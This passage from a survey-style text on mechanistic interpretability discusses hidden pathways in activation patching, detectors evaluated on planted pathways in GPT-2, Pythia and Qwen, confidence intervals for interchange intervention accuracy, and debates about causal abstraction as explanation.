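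The penalty reduces all divergence along these directions, harmful or not, and the researchers stress that less divergence does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. The penalty also needs ordinary inputs that have the required combination of values. In the cancellation example, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal on every ordinary input, so a swap that makes them differ has no natural target.

Other methods change the patched activation directly. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a billion activations. The model adds noise to an edited activation and then removes the noise, which moves the activation back towards the natural distribution. When they used it to steer a language model towards a concept, the text was more fluent for the same strength of steering. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations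 along the curved surface where natural ones lie. On the circle, this would mean following the arc instead of cutting across. All these methods rely on the assumption that an activation closer to the natural ones is safer.

### Planting hidden pathways in language models

Nobody knows which hidden pathways exist in a trained network, so it is hard to check whether a method detects them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted their own pathways. They ran 1,405,500 interventions on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, across 928 configurations of model, task, patched location, pathway and random seed.

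One task was verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The keys near the cabinet". The other was choosing "he" or "she" after sentences such as "The king from Paris said that". Each configuration with planted pathways had 24 extra units, which read the activations $x$ at a layer after the patch:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b).$$

Here $u$ is the direction that the unit reads, and the threshold $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. The units are therefore inactive on every benchmark prompt and don't change the model's answers. A patch can raise $u \cdot x$ above $b$, and the unit then pushes the output towards one answer.

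Liu and Chen sent the units' output to four kinds of places:

- **Silent:** new units that write to the output and are inactive on all benchmark prompts.
- **Hijacked:** one existing neuron, which the pathway drives outside its usual range.
- **Distributed:** 64 existing neurons, also without a limit on their range.
- **In-range:** 128 existing neurons, each kept within its usual range, so that only their combination is unusual. The point $(r, r)$ outside the circle is unusual in the same way, since $r$ is an ordinary value for each coordinate.

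A patch counted as successful if the model gave the answer that matched the source. The patch was then repeated with the planted units switched off. If the answer flipped back, the original patch had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

### How well the detectors worked

A useful detector should give wrong-mechanism successes higher scores than genuine ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two wrong-mechanism successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The wrong-mechanism success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Below 0.5, genuine successes tend to score higher than wrong-mechanism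 ones.

The simplest detectors measure how far the patched activation is from natural ones. Liu and Chen tested the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through 30 nearby ones. On the pronoun task, both distances had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46 in every model, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes. Neither distance had an AUROC above 0.62 on either task.

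Liu and Chen suggest that this happens because a planted pathway can change the answer after a small, ordinary-looking move, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. When they included unsuccessful patches, the distance to the fitted surface had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.84 for detecting patches in which the pathway supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers. But a researcher who wants to know whether a successful patch supports a causal model needs to distinguish between successful patches.

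Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks at what happens after the patch. It records the range of each later MLP neuron on ordinary prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. It then repeats the patched run with every later neuron forced to stay within its range. If $\text{LD}$ is the logit difference after the patch and $\text{LD}_\Pi$ is the logit difference with these limits in place, the score is

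$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD} - \text{LD}_\Pi)\big)}{\text{median of } |\text{LD}| \text{ on ordinary prompts}}.$$

A score of 1 means that unusual activity contributed as much margin as a typical ordinary run has in total. A variant first moves each layer's activations onto a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations. This step can also remove unusual combinations. The table shows each detector's lowest and highest average AUROC across the models and tasks, counting only successful patches.

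| Detector | Silent, hijacked and distributed pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| distance to the fitted surface | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| distance scaled by natural variation (Mahalanobis) | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| adding the unnatural part of the patch to ordinary runs | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| limiting later neurons to their ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| moving later activations onto fitted surfaces, then limiting them | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

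Grant and colleagues proposed the third detector as an approximate test for harmful divergence. Limiting the ranges works much better for the first three kinds of pathway, but it was designed to detect those kinds. Liu and Chen therefore treat those results as a sanity check and the in-range pathways as the real test.

No detector is reliable for in-range pathways. Limiting the ranges scored 0.94 for verb agreement in GPT-2 but only 0.39 for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B. The fitted surfaces raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and for verb agreement in Qwen. For pronouns, they reached only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen.

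These results are a problem for tools that rely on distance at the patched site. One such tool is part of *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers. It labels a patch pernicious if the patch has both a large Mahalanobis distance and a large effect. This rule would miss a patch that stays close to natural activations but succeeds through the wrong mechanism, and it could flag a patch that needs a large move to succeed through the right one. Nadaf describes the tool as only a partial mitigation.

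### Training DAS with hidden pathways present

A patch may activate a hidden pathway by accident, but DAS adjusts its directions to produce the right output through any available pathway. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijacked or distributed pathways, those pathways supplied most of the margin in 81% to 100% of the successes on the pronoun task. On verb agreement, they did so in at most 7% of the successes in GPT-2, but in 47% to 76% in Qwen. In-range pathways supplied most of the margin much less often, in 6% to 25% of the successes on the pronoun task.

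They also tried restricted DAS, which had to avoid the 32 directions along which the activations varied most and the direction that ordinary DAS had learned in the unmodified model. These exclusions should have left little of the real variable to find. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, restricted DAS still succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples when the first three kinds of pathway were present, and all of those successes depended mainly on the pathways. A high IIA can therefore come from a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues' illusion, which joins an inert direction to a dormant one, is an earlier example.

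*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points to one possible reason. The usual DAS loss reaches zero only if the patched model is completely certain of the target answer. Copying the whole activation from the source doesn't usually make the model that certain, so training can keep rewarding effects larger than that copy produces. An alternative loss compares the patched output with the model's actual output on the source, which removes the reward for complete certainty.

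Liu and Chen penalized unnatural activity in later layers during DAS training. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, the penalty reduced the share of successes that depended mainly on the first three kinds of pathway from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS could usually find the model's own mechanism with the penalty in place. The penalty did much less for restricted DAS, whose remaining successes on the pronoun task still relied on those pathways at least 92% of the time. Liu and Chen didn't test the penalty on larger models.

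### What happens without planted pathways

Planted pathways can show what a detector misses but not how common hidden pathways are, so Liu and Chen also tested the unmodified models, adding the indirect object task for all but Pythia-1.4B. For ordinary patching, mean-difference patching and DAS, the Hidden-Pathway Contribution was above 1 in at most 0.8% of successes on average in any model and task.

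In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS often succeeded when it had to avoid only the main direction of variation and the direction ordinary DAS had learned. None of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. The real variable probably extends beyond the excluded directions, so success under a restriction is weak evidence of an illusion.

In Qwen, by contrast, 49 of 154 restricted-DAS successes on verb agreement (32%) scored above 1 when the search excluded one main direction, as did 47 of 155 (30%) when it excluded four. On pronouns, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All these cases came from patches at the last token, where only 2 of 808 ordinary DAS successes scored above 1. Restricted DAS succeeded on only about 6% of verb-agreement examples, so the 32% and 30% are shares of a small group.

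Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the correct mechanism in an unmodified model. Forcing neurons into their usual ranges can also cause later layers to compensate, which could inflate the score. Still, about two thirds of the cases also scored above 1 in a related test that first removed unusual combinations.

The low rates elsewhere are evidence against only some kinds of pathway. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through the first three kinds, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. The detector also examines only MLP neurons at the last position, so it can miss pathways through attention or other positions. GPT-2 and Pythia may therefore contain hidden pathways that this test could not have found.

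### An order for the checks

A researcher with a successful patch can start with the cheap checks and move on to the more demanding ones.

1. **State the claim and choose similar inputs.** A claim that a direction can control the output needs fewer checks than a claim that the network normally uses it. Closely matched inputs also limit the interactions between components that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured, which makes the result easier to interpret.
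2. **Report the divergence and include a control.** *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared patched activations with natural variation at two neighbouring tokens. The patches moved both by similar amounts, but one recovered 24.3% of the effect on the model's stated confidence and the other −1.4%. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, though a hidden pathway could still be specific to one token.
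3. **Compare the effect with that of a whole-vector patch.** If a few learned directions have a larger effect than copying everything from the source, they may be doing more than transferring a variable.
4. **Limit later neurons to their usual ranges.** If the answer changes back, the patch probably relied on activity that ordinary runs with that answer don't show. Repeating the test with fitted surfaces may reveal unusual combinations.
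5. **Change the context.** This can expose dormant changes. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) found that its patches preserved 92% to 99% of the words that followed, but also reported how far they moved the activations, since unchanged behaviour doesn't rule out dormant effects.
6. **Retrain learned directions with a penalty on unnatural later activity.** If success disappears, the original directions may have depended on that activity.

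Passing all six would still not rule out an in-range pathway.

### Comparison with unnatural inputs

Blacking out part of a brain scan also puts a network in a state that training did not prepare it for. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that changing the input does cause the output to change, but that the response may depend on the network's random starting weights and the designer's choices instead of on what the network learned from data. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and a researcher then replaces a word with a mask token that the classifier never saw in training. The classifier's output reveals little about how it uses words.

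The same reasoning applies to patched activations, because training never adjusted the later layers to handle the combinations that patching creates. But an unnatural activation is harder to notice than black squares on a scan. It is a list of thousands of numbers, and Liu and Chen's results show that its distance from ordinary activations can be misleading.

The remedy for unfamiliar inputs, training the network on them, is also poorly suited to patched activations. Hase and colleagues trained text classifiers on inputs with most words removed, which lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. Training a network on patched activations could make those familiar too, but it could also change the mechanism that the researcher set out to study.

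## How far a test result extends: samples, subsets of inputs and new inputs

A researcher could test all 256 pairs of inputs in the four-bit circuit, but the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of a language model is an estimate from a sample. It applies only to inputs like those in the sample.

### The margin of error

If a network matches the causal model in 95 of 100 interventions, the 95% confidence interval for its IIA runs from about 89% to 98%. Two alignments that score 95% and 91% on 100 pairs each may therefore be equally good. With 950 matches in 1,000, the interval narrows to about 93.5% to 96.3%.

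These intervals are valid only if the pairs are independent draws. A researcher can make 10,000 pairs out of 100 inputs, but one unusual input then affects 199 of them, so the true margin of error is wider than it would be for 10,000 independent pairs.

A perfect score doesn't rule out rare failures. After 30 matches in 30 interventions, the IIA could still be as low as 88%. If a failure affects 1% of pairs, it takes 299 pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) checked this relationship on small transformers that a compiler had built from a known program for ranking tokens. The causal model being tested was wrong only when the first token was the smallest, which happens in one of every $\ell$ sequences of $\ell$ tokens. Detecting the error 95% of the time took about $2.5\ell$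 interventions. The number needed depended on how rare the error was, not on the size of the network.

### Stopping early and picking the best score

An ordinary confidence interval also requires the researcher to fix the sample size in advance. If the true IIA is 90%, a researcher who tests 100 pairs has about a 6% chance of scoring 95% or more. If the researcher checks the score after every 20 pairs and stops as soon as it reaches 95%, the chance rises to about 45%.

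Searching many places in a network has a similar effect. Suppose a researcher tries 20 places, each with a true IIA of 80%, and tests each on a separate set of 50 pairs. The chance that at least one place scores 90% or more is about 63%. Distributed alignment search (DAS) often tries many more than 20 combinations of layer, position and size.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses early stopping with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every test, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true value. The researcher can therefore look at any time and stop for any reason. In the simplest version, the interval after $n$ tests extends on each side of the observed score by

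$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the allowed chance of error, such as 0.05, and $\delta_n$ is the part of it assigned to the $n$th interval. The parts add up to $\delta$, so the chance that any interval ever misses the true value is at most $\delta$. This protection makes the intervals wider. After 100 tests, the margin is 26 percentage points, compared with 14 for the same type of interval with a fixed sample size.

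A second version of the interval is usually much narrower. For each candidate value $m$ of the score, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each test that the true value is not $m$. If $m$ is the true value, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval consists of all values of $m$ for which the gambler has not yet reached 20 units. When nearly every test succeeds, bets against low values make money quickly, so the interval shrinks fast.

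Asiaee tried both versions on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The simpler models were compressed copies that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped randomly chosen kept units between two images, in both the original and the copy, and compared the predicted digits. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best copy with 256 units agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. The betting version needed 64 tests to establish agreement of at least 90%, and the simple version needed 1,141. When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, the same copy agreed only 68.9% of the time. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports which interventions it averages over.

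In a second experiment, Asiaee restored the clean activations of sets of attention heads in GPT-2 small and measured how much of the model's performance on the indirect object task returned. Restoring three heads recovered 96.4%, and restoring thirteen recovered 97.2%. After 2,000 prompts, the betting intervals extended about half a percentage point on either side and still overlapped, so they don't establish that the extra ten heads help. Testing both sets on the same prompts and analysing the differences between their results would be more sensitive.

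To correct for searching many candidate places, a researcher can divide the allowed chance of error by the number of places. For 20 places, each interval would need 99.75% confidence instead of 95%. The researcher can also choose the best place on one sample and score it on another.

Testers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, then reweight the results so that they still estimate the original average. In Asiaee's comparison, this needed more tests than plain random sampling. Over five runs, random sampling took a median of 88 tests to show that a poor model was below 70%, while sampling guided by earlier failures took 118. To show that a good model was above 90%, random sampling took a median of 1,217 tests and guided sampling took 3,800.

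All these intervals apply only to the chosen score. Asiaee points out that a precise estimate of fidelity does not show whether the causal model describes the right mechanism.

### Finding the inputs on which a causal model holds

An IIA of 90% can mean that the causal model is right about 90% of the time on every kind of input, or that it is always right on 80% of the input pairs and right half the time on the other 20%. The second case is more useful to know about because it suggests that the network processes an identifiable group of inputs differently.

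In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for such groups by drawing a graph. Each input is a point, and a line joins two inputs if interchange interventions between them match the causal model in both directions and for every variable. If every input in a group is joined to every other, the causal model holds exactly on that group. The 2020 search for groups of sentence pairs in BERT used the same idea. Finding the largest such group is computationally hard, so Li and colleagues use an approximate search and accept groups with at least 98% of the possible lines. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, which tests whether the division extends beyond the inputs in the graph.

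Their first example is a version of GPT-2 small that they trained on a logic task, in which the answer is "true" if conditions A and B both hold, or if condition C holds. They deliberately started with a causal model whose only variable was the answer. At an early position, DAS found directions with an IIA of about 78%.

We would expect roughly this score if the directions carry only C. Copying them from the source would then give the patched run the source's C but the base's A and B, while the causal model predicts the source's full answer. If each condition holds half the time, the two inputs agree on "A and B" in 62.5% of pairs, and the prediction is always right for those pairs. It is right half the time in the other 37.5%, so the overall IIA would be 81%.

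The graph separated the inputs where A and B both hold from the rest, which suggested adding "A and B" to the causal model as a variable. Repeating the procedure on this variable then separated A from B. Li and colleagues conclude that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)". Their conclusion would be more convincing if a search for the variables "A or C" and "B or C" failed.

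In the second example, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as who filled the cup. The causal model had one variable, the position of the relevant statement in the list. Only 24% of pairs of inputs were joined, but most of the inputs in the well-explained group had questions about the first three statements or the last. A classifier that used only the position picked out a group with an IIA of 90%, and one that used sparse autoencoder features reached 98%. Gemma seems to find statements by position near the ends of the list and to rely on something else in the middle.

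The third example is weaker. Li and colleagues looked for the variable "language spoken in this city" in Llama-3.1-8B. The IIA on new pairs was 14.3%, but they found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should not change the answer, so directions with no effect on the output would also get a high IIA. A high score within a group is evidence for a causal model only if the group contains pairs for which the model predicts a change.

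All three graphs also leave out inputs that the network answered wrongly. This separates failures of the explanation from failures at the task, but it means the results don't cover the network's mistakes.

### Intermediate variables and omitted parts

IIA can miss a wrong intermediate variable or the influence of activations outside the alignment, as it did in the small circuits. To study how much this matters, Méloux and colleagues compared more than thirty measures on systems whose correct explanations are known.

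One study built ten pairs, each with a detailed system and a simpler causal model of it. In one pair, the gas laws summarize a simulation of moving particles. In another, a diagram of logic gates summarizes the transistors of a 1970s microprocessor. The study then broke each explanation on purpose and checked which measures detected the damage. Measures that compare only outputs, sensitivity to inputs or the information in internal states did not reliably separate good explanations from broken ones. Measures based on interventions separated them much better.

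They also introduced their own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). To compute it, they set one or more variables of the causal model to random values, set the corresponding parts of the detailed system to matching values, and average the difference between the results. These results can include intermediate variables as well as outputs. In some tests they also add noise to parts that the causal model omits, which should change nothing if those parts are irrelevant.

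Six further experiments used small systems with subtler errors, and CAE detected the errors in all six. The table shows the results for IIA and for a version of CAE that leaves the omitted parts alone.

| Error in the causal model | Example | IIA | CAE without added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignores an outside cause | an omitted resource also affects the number of prey | missed | missed |
| ignores a backup route | the output is also 1 whenever two omitted variables differ | missed | missed |
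| wrong intermediate value | $m$ is $2x$, but the model has $3x$ and corrects for it later | missed | detected |
| false intermediate step | $x$ affects $y$ directly, but the model routes the effect through $m$ | detected | detected |
| wrong rule for unused values | the rules differ only at $m = 1$, which no input produces | detected | detected |
| missing intermediate step | $x$ affects $y$ through $m$, but the model has a direct effect | missed | detected |

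The first three misses follow from what IIA leaves out, but the last two rows are surprising. In the last row, the system computes $m = 2x + 1$ and $y = 1.5m + 0.5$, while the wrong model computes $y = 3x + 2$ without using $m$. With 0 as the base and 1 as the source, swapping $m$ gives $y = 5$ in the system and $y = 2$ in the wrong model, so an interchange test should detect the error. In the second-to-last row, the test should miss the error, because a swap takes $m$ from a real run and can never set it to 1. The benchmark's version of IIA seems to differ from the usual definition, so its score of two out of six may not apply to other versions.

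CAE is also harder to use on a trained network because it needs a rule for turning any value of a causal variable into activations. Méloux and colleagues wrote this rule by hand for their systems. Random values and added noise can push a network into states that ordinary inputs never produce, and a failure there may not be evidence about its normal mechanism. For example, the rule that differs only at $m = 1$ matches the system on every real input and is wrong only about a state that no real input produces. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived alignment can pass their test, as it can pass an interchange test.

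The evidence for adding noise comes mainly from the small experiments, because only two of the ten main systems had omitted parts. But a researcher can easily apply a milder form of the idea by replacing activations outside the alignment with values from other inputs, as causal scrubbing does, and checking that the output stays the same.

### Predicting which answers will be right on new kinds of input

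If a causal model describes how a network solves a task, it should help predict the network's behavior on inputs that differ from those used to find the model. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by using causal variables to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly.

Their main method is counterfactual simulation. For the price task, they first used DAS on ordinary prompts to find the directions that carry each comparison between the price and a limit. They then copied a new prompt's activations along those directions into runs on several prompts that the model had answered correctly, and checked how often the output matched the causal model's prediction. If it rarely matched, they predicted that the model's answer to the new prompt was wrong.

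They compared this with the model's confidence in its own answer and with probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The five tasks were the price task, the indirect object task, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, and obeying an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter. Each task had two altered versions, which lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points.

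The table gives AUROCs for one altered version of each task. The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The confidence column shows the best of four confidence measures.

| Change to the prompt | Confidence | Probe at the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| lira signs instead of dollar signs | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
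| Chinese names in the indirect object task | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| example cities all from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| an extra option reading "The correct answer is A" | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| a reworded question about a Harry Potter passage | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten altered versions. On ordinary inputs, it was best on only two of the five tasks, the indirect object task and the country task. On ordinary price prompts, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. With lira signs, the probe fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. The probe had apparently learned indicators of a right answer that did not carry over to the new format.

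This is good evidence that some causal variables remain useful beyond the prompts used to find them. There would be no reason to expect that of a lookup table. The evidence is strongest for the price and indirect object tasks, where the variables are intermediate steps. In the country task, the variable is the answer itself, so the method mostly checks whether the answer is preserved when moved to another prompt. The experiments also predict only whether an answer is right, not what a wrong answer will be.

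On ordinary inputs, directions with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some directions in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. When two alignments have a similar IIA, they recommend choosing the one that predicts behaviour better.

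### Stating the assumptions

Even a precise score that holds on new inputs supports a claim about mechanism only under further assumptions. Lin and Liu list two for DAS. The correspondence between network and causal model must survive intervention, and the search must have found a real correspondence rather than an artefact of optimization. Of the ten papers they audited in detail, five treated a score such as faithfulness or alignment accuracy as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it, and three did so in part. The two that stated the assumptions separately were both studies of how such scores can fail.

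In a second audit, two people each classified the same 30 papers. They found no paper with a dedicated section on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 that gave a score instead of stating their assumptions, depending on how disagreements were resolved. But they read only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract would rarely show whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so their finding none is weak evidence that the papers lack one. They also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions.

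Lin and Liu want papers to identify causal claims in the abstract, number their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. They acknowledge the objection that lists of assumptions could become boilerplate. To be useful, an assumption would have to be specific enough to be wrong, such as "no later layer reads the price except through these directions".

### What to report

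A report of an intervention test should state:

- **The claim:** whether the result is meant to show that certain activations can control the output or that the network normally uses them.
- **The inputs and interventions:** how the researcher drew the pairs, which inputs the researcher excluded, and how often the causal model predicted a change in the output.
- **The uncertainty:** the number of independent inputs and pairs, a confidence interval, and the rule for stopping.
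- **The search:** how many causal models, places and sizes the researcher tried, and the chosen alignment's score on fresh pairs.
- **The failures:** scores for separate groups of inputs, including inputs that the network gets wrong.
- **The untested parts:** which intermediate variables and omitted activations the researcher checked.
- **The reach:** scores on altered kinds of input, with the alignment left unchanged.
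- **The assumptions:** what the causal claim depends on, and which result would count against it.

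## Whether a passed test meets the two definitions

An interchange test compares a network with a causal model, and it can succeed even if nobody understands either of them. The sensitivity definition of interpretability concerns what a person can predict, and the understanding definition concerns whether a person understands the cause of a decision. A passed test can help meet both definitions, depending on what the test compared and who reads the causal model.

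### What a tested causal model predicts

Suppose the spare-income model is an exact causal abstraction of the bank's network. A loan officer who knows the model can work out by subtraction what would happen if an applicant had lower debts, a smaller instalment or both. The officer can also work out what would happen if a researcher set the hidden node to 2,200. Geiger and colleagues point out that the translation in a constructive abstraction always covers both changes to the inputs and interchange interventions on hidden variables, so the network and the causal model agree on what each of these changes would do.

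Circuit $M$ uses only three gates to predict the hand-built network's output for every input and every swap. A table of outputs needs a row for every input and contains nothing about hidden variables.

In practice, researchers usually have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) score from a sample, which gives a weaker guarantee. IIA normally records whether the final answers match, not how close the network was to a different answer. The bank refuses both an applicant who would keep 1,490 and one who would keep 300, but a slightly smaller loan would help only the first. Comparing only approvals and refusals misses this difference. The definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* is stricter, because it compares the predicted change in a logit with the observed change. Researchers could apply the same standard to interchange interventions by giving the causal model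 a numerical output.

Even a perfect score leaves out small changes if the causal model has no values for them. For the input 0010, the hand-built network has $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $Y = 0.01$, so it answers 0. If we raise the first input from 0 to 0.01, $a$ becomes 0.01 and

$$Y = |0.01 - 1| - 0.99(0.01 + 1) = 0.99 - 0.9999 = -0.0099,$$

which changes the answer to 1. $M$ makes no prediction about this because its inputs are bits. That doesn't matter for a network that only ever receives bits, but incomes and pixel values vary almost continuously. The small changes that Slack and colleagues had in mind can fall between the values that a causal model distinguishes.

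A causal model also makes no prediction about input features that it leaves out. The model for the price task has variables for the price and the limits but not for the wording of the question, so Wu and colleagues had to test separately whether rewording the question mattered.

A high IIA also doesn't guarantee that the causal model predicts the network's ordinary answers. Sutter and colleagues define causal abstraction so that the causal model and the network must give the same output on every input under study. But a pair in an IIA test checks an ordinary run only if its base and source are the same. If a researcher drew pairs at random from 1,000 inputs, only about one pair in 1,000 would have the same base and source.

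Sutter and colleagues aligned untrained language models with a causal model of the indirect object task. This is an extreme case, because the causal model would not have predicted the language models' outputs. Researchers therefore need to report agreement on unmodified inputs as a separate score.

### Woodward's account of explanation

Woodward's view of explanation brings the two definitions closer together. He holds that explaining something means answering what-if questions about interventions. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because moving the needle by hand would not change the weather. The intervention only has to be possible in principle, so the account also applies to brains and economies.

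Geiger and colleagues apply this account to computation by treating a computational explanation as a causal explanation in which a program or circuit specifies the causal structure. Researchers can then use a causal model that abstracts a network as a guide to controlling it, often in terms that people already use, such as "same shape". The control is modular, since a researcher can set one variable and leave the others as they were. Geiger and colleagues find it hard to imagine what more anyone could demand of an explanation of one precisely defined behaviour of one network at one time.

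They also accept that people seldom have such a narrow goal, and that a good explanation has to suit the interests, limitations and background knowledge of the people who will use it.

The most accurate causal model isn't always the best explanation by that standard. Suppose a fault in the hand-built network keeps $h_4$ at zero. The network then treats a final 01 as a matching pair, so it wrongly outputs 1 for 0001. For swaps of the first gate, the IIA of $M$ falls from 100% to 75%, because $M$ is wrong whenever the base ends in 01. A modified circuit, $M^*$, which counts a final 01 as a match, scores 100%.

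But $M$ explains the wrong answer better, as the result of the network mistaking two different bits for equal ones. Under $M^*$ this isn't a mistake, because whatever the network does counts as the rule. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case and suggest that the simpler, less accurate model may explain more. This could be because it predicts new behaviour better, or because a larger system around the network tends to correct the odd answer as an error. A researcher who used only IIA to choose between the two models would choose $M^*$.

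### What the definition leaves to the reader

Woodward's account describes what an explanation must contain, but someone also has to understand it, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't include this requirement. Every network is a causal abstraction of itself. If we align each activation with itself, IIA is 100%, and the "causal model" may have billions of variables. A model that maps inputs directly to outputs also passes. Neither model helps anyone understand how the network works. The useful causal models are somewhere in between, and the definition gives no reason to prefer them.

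Passing the test doesn't require the variables to mean anything to people, either. If a researcher renames "spare income" as $V_1$, the causal model still passes, but a loan officer would learn much less from it.

Geiger and colleagues use criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding to connect variables with the world, as do Ayonrinde and Jaburi. By these criteria, an activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information for its task, and if the activation can misrepresent the property. Interchange interventions mostly provide evidence about whether the network uses the information. Even an activation that meets all three criteria could represent a property that people have no word for.

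Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a network's concept "alien" if people could never understand it, even with good explanations and plenty of time. If such concepts were important to what networks do, researchers could build a causal model that passed every test and still not understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand most or all of what matters in a network's behaviour. They offer no argument for this, but say that interpretability research depends on at least the conjecture's weaker form.

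Feucht and colleagues' study of months gives the conjecture a little support. Few people would have guessed that Llama represents a total by facts such as "even" and "ends in 4", but anyone can understand this once it is pointed out. But a single arithmetic task is a favourable case, because people already have the concepts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also link understanding to compression, since a good explanation captures many observations in a short form. Shortness isn't enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand. The best explanation, and therefore the right size for a causal model, also depends on what its reader wants to do. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly.

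### Whether causal abstraction is enough

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues present causal abstraction as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their internal mechanisms. One good reason to accept this is that causal abstraction gives researchers a common language for methods that had seemed unrelated, including LIME, mediation analysis, activation patching and causal scrubbing. It also lets researchers state how a network works in a form that an experiment can refute.

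Sutter and colleagues reply that the definition is empty unless researchers also assume something about how networks encode information. They describe three possible assumptions: that each variable has its own neurons, that it lies in a linear subspace, or that it may lie in a curved region of any shape. Because arbitrary maps let nearly every causal model pass, a researcher who reports that a causal model passed also needs to state which assumption the test used.

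Geiger and colleagues read the theorem more positively. They compare it to results showing that any agent that does well at a certain task must have some matching internal structure. On this reading, the proof gives a method for finding interventions that control a network in the way an algorithm prescribes.

The two groups disagree less than this may suggest, since both deny that passing with an unlimited map explains how a network works. They differ mainly on whether restrictions on the map should come from assumptions about encoding, as Sutter and colleagues propose, or from what people want to predict, as Geiger and colleagues propose. The understanding definition seems to need restrictions of both kinds. A lookup table can make a network do what a causal model prescribes, but the causal model's explanation of the network's decision on an ordinary run is still false.

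Explanatory faithfulness, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose as the goal of mechanistic interpretability, is meant to rule out such cases, and it correctly excludes $M'$ as an explanation of the hand-built network. But comparing an explanation's steps with the network's requires a rule for deciding when a step such as "the first two bits match" agrees with a list of activations. That rule is another alignment map, so we must again decide which maps to allow.

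Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found several causal models that fitted the same network, which makes this claim hard to rely on in practice. The paper recommends that researchers reconsider how much uniqueness matters and state the practical purpose of an explanation.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

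Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people by asking them to predict the model's behaviour. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the original input, output and explanation, then predict the output for a changed input. Counterfactual simulation is close to a direct test of the sensitivity definition.

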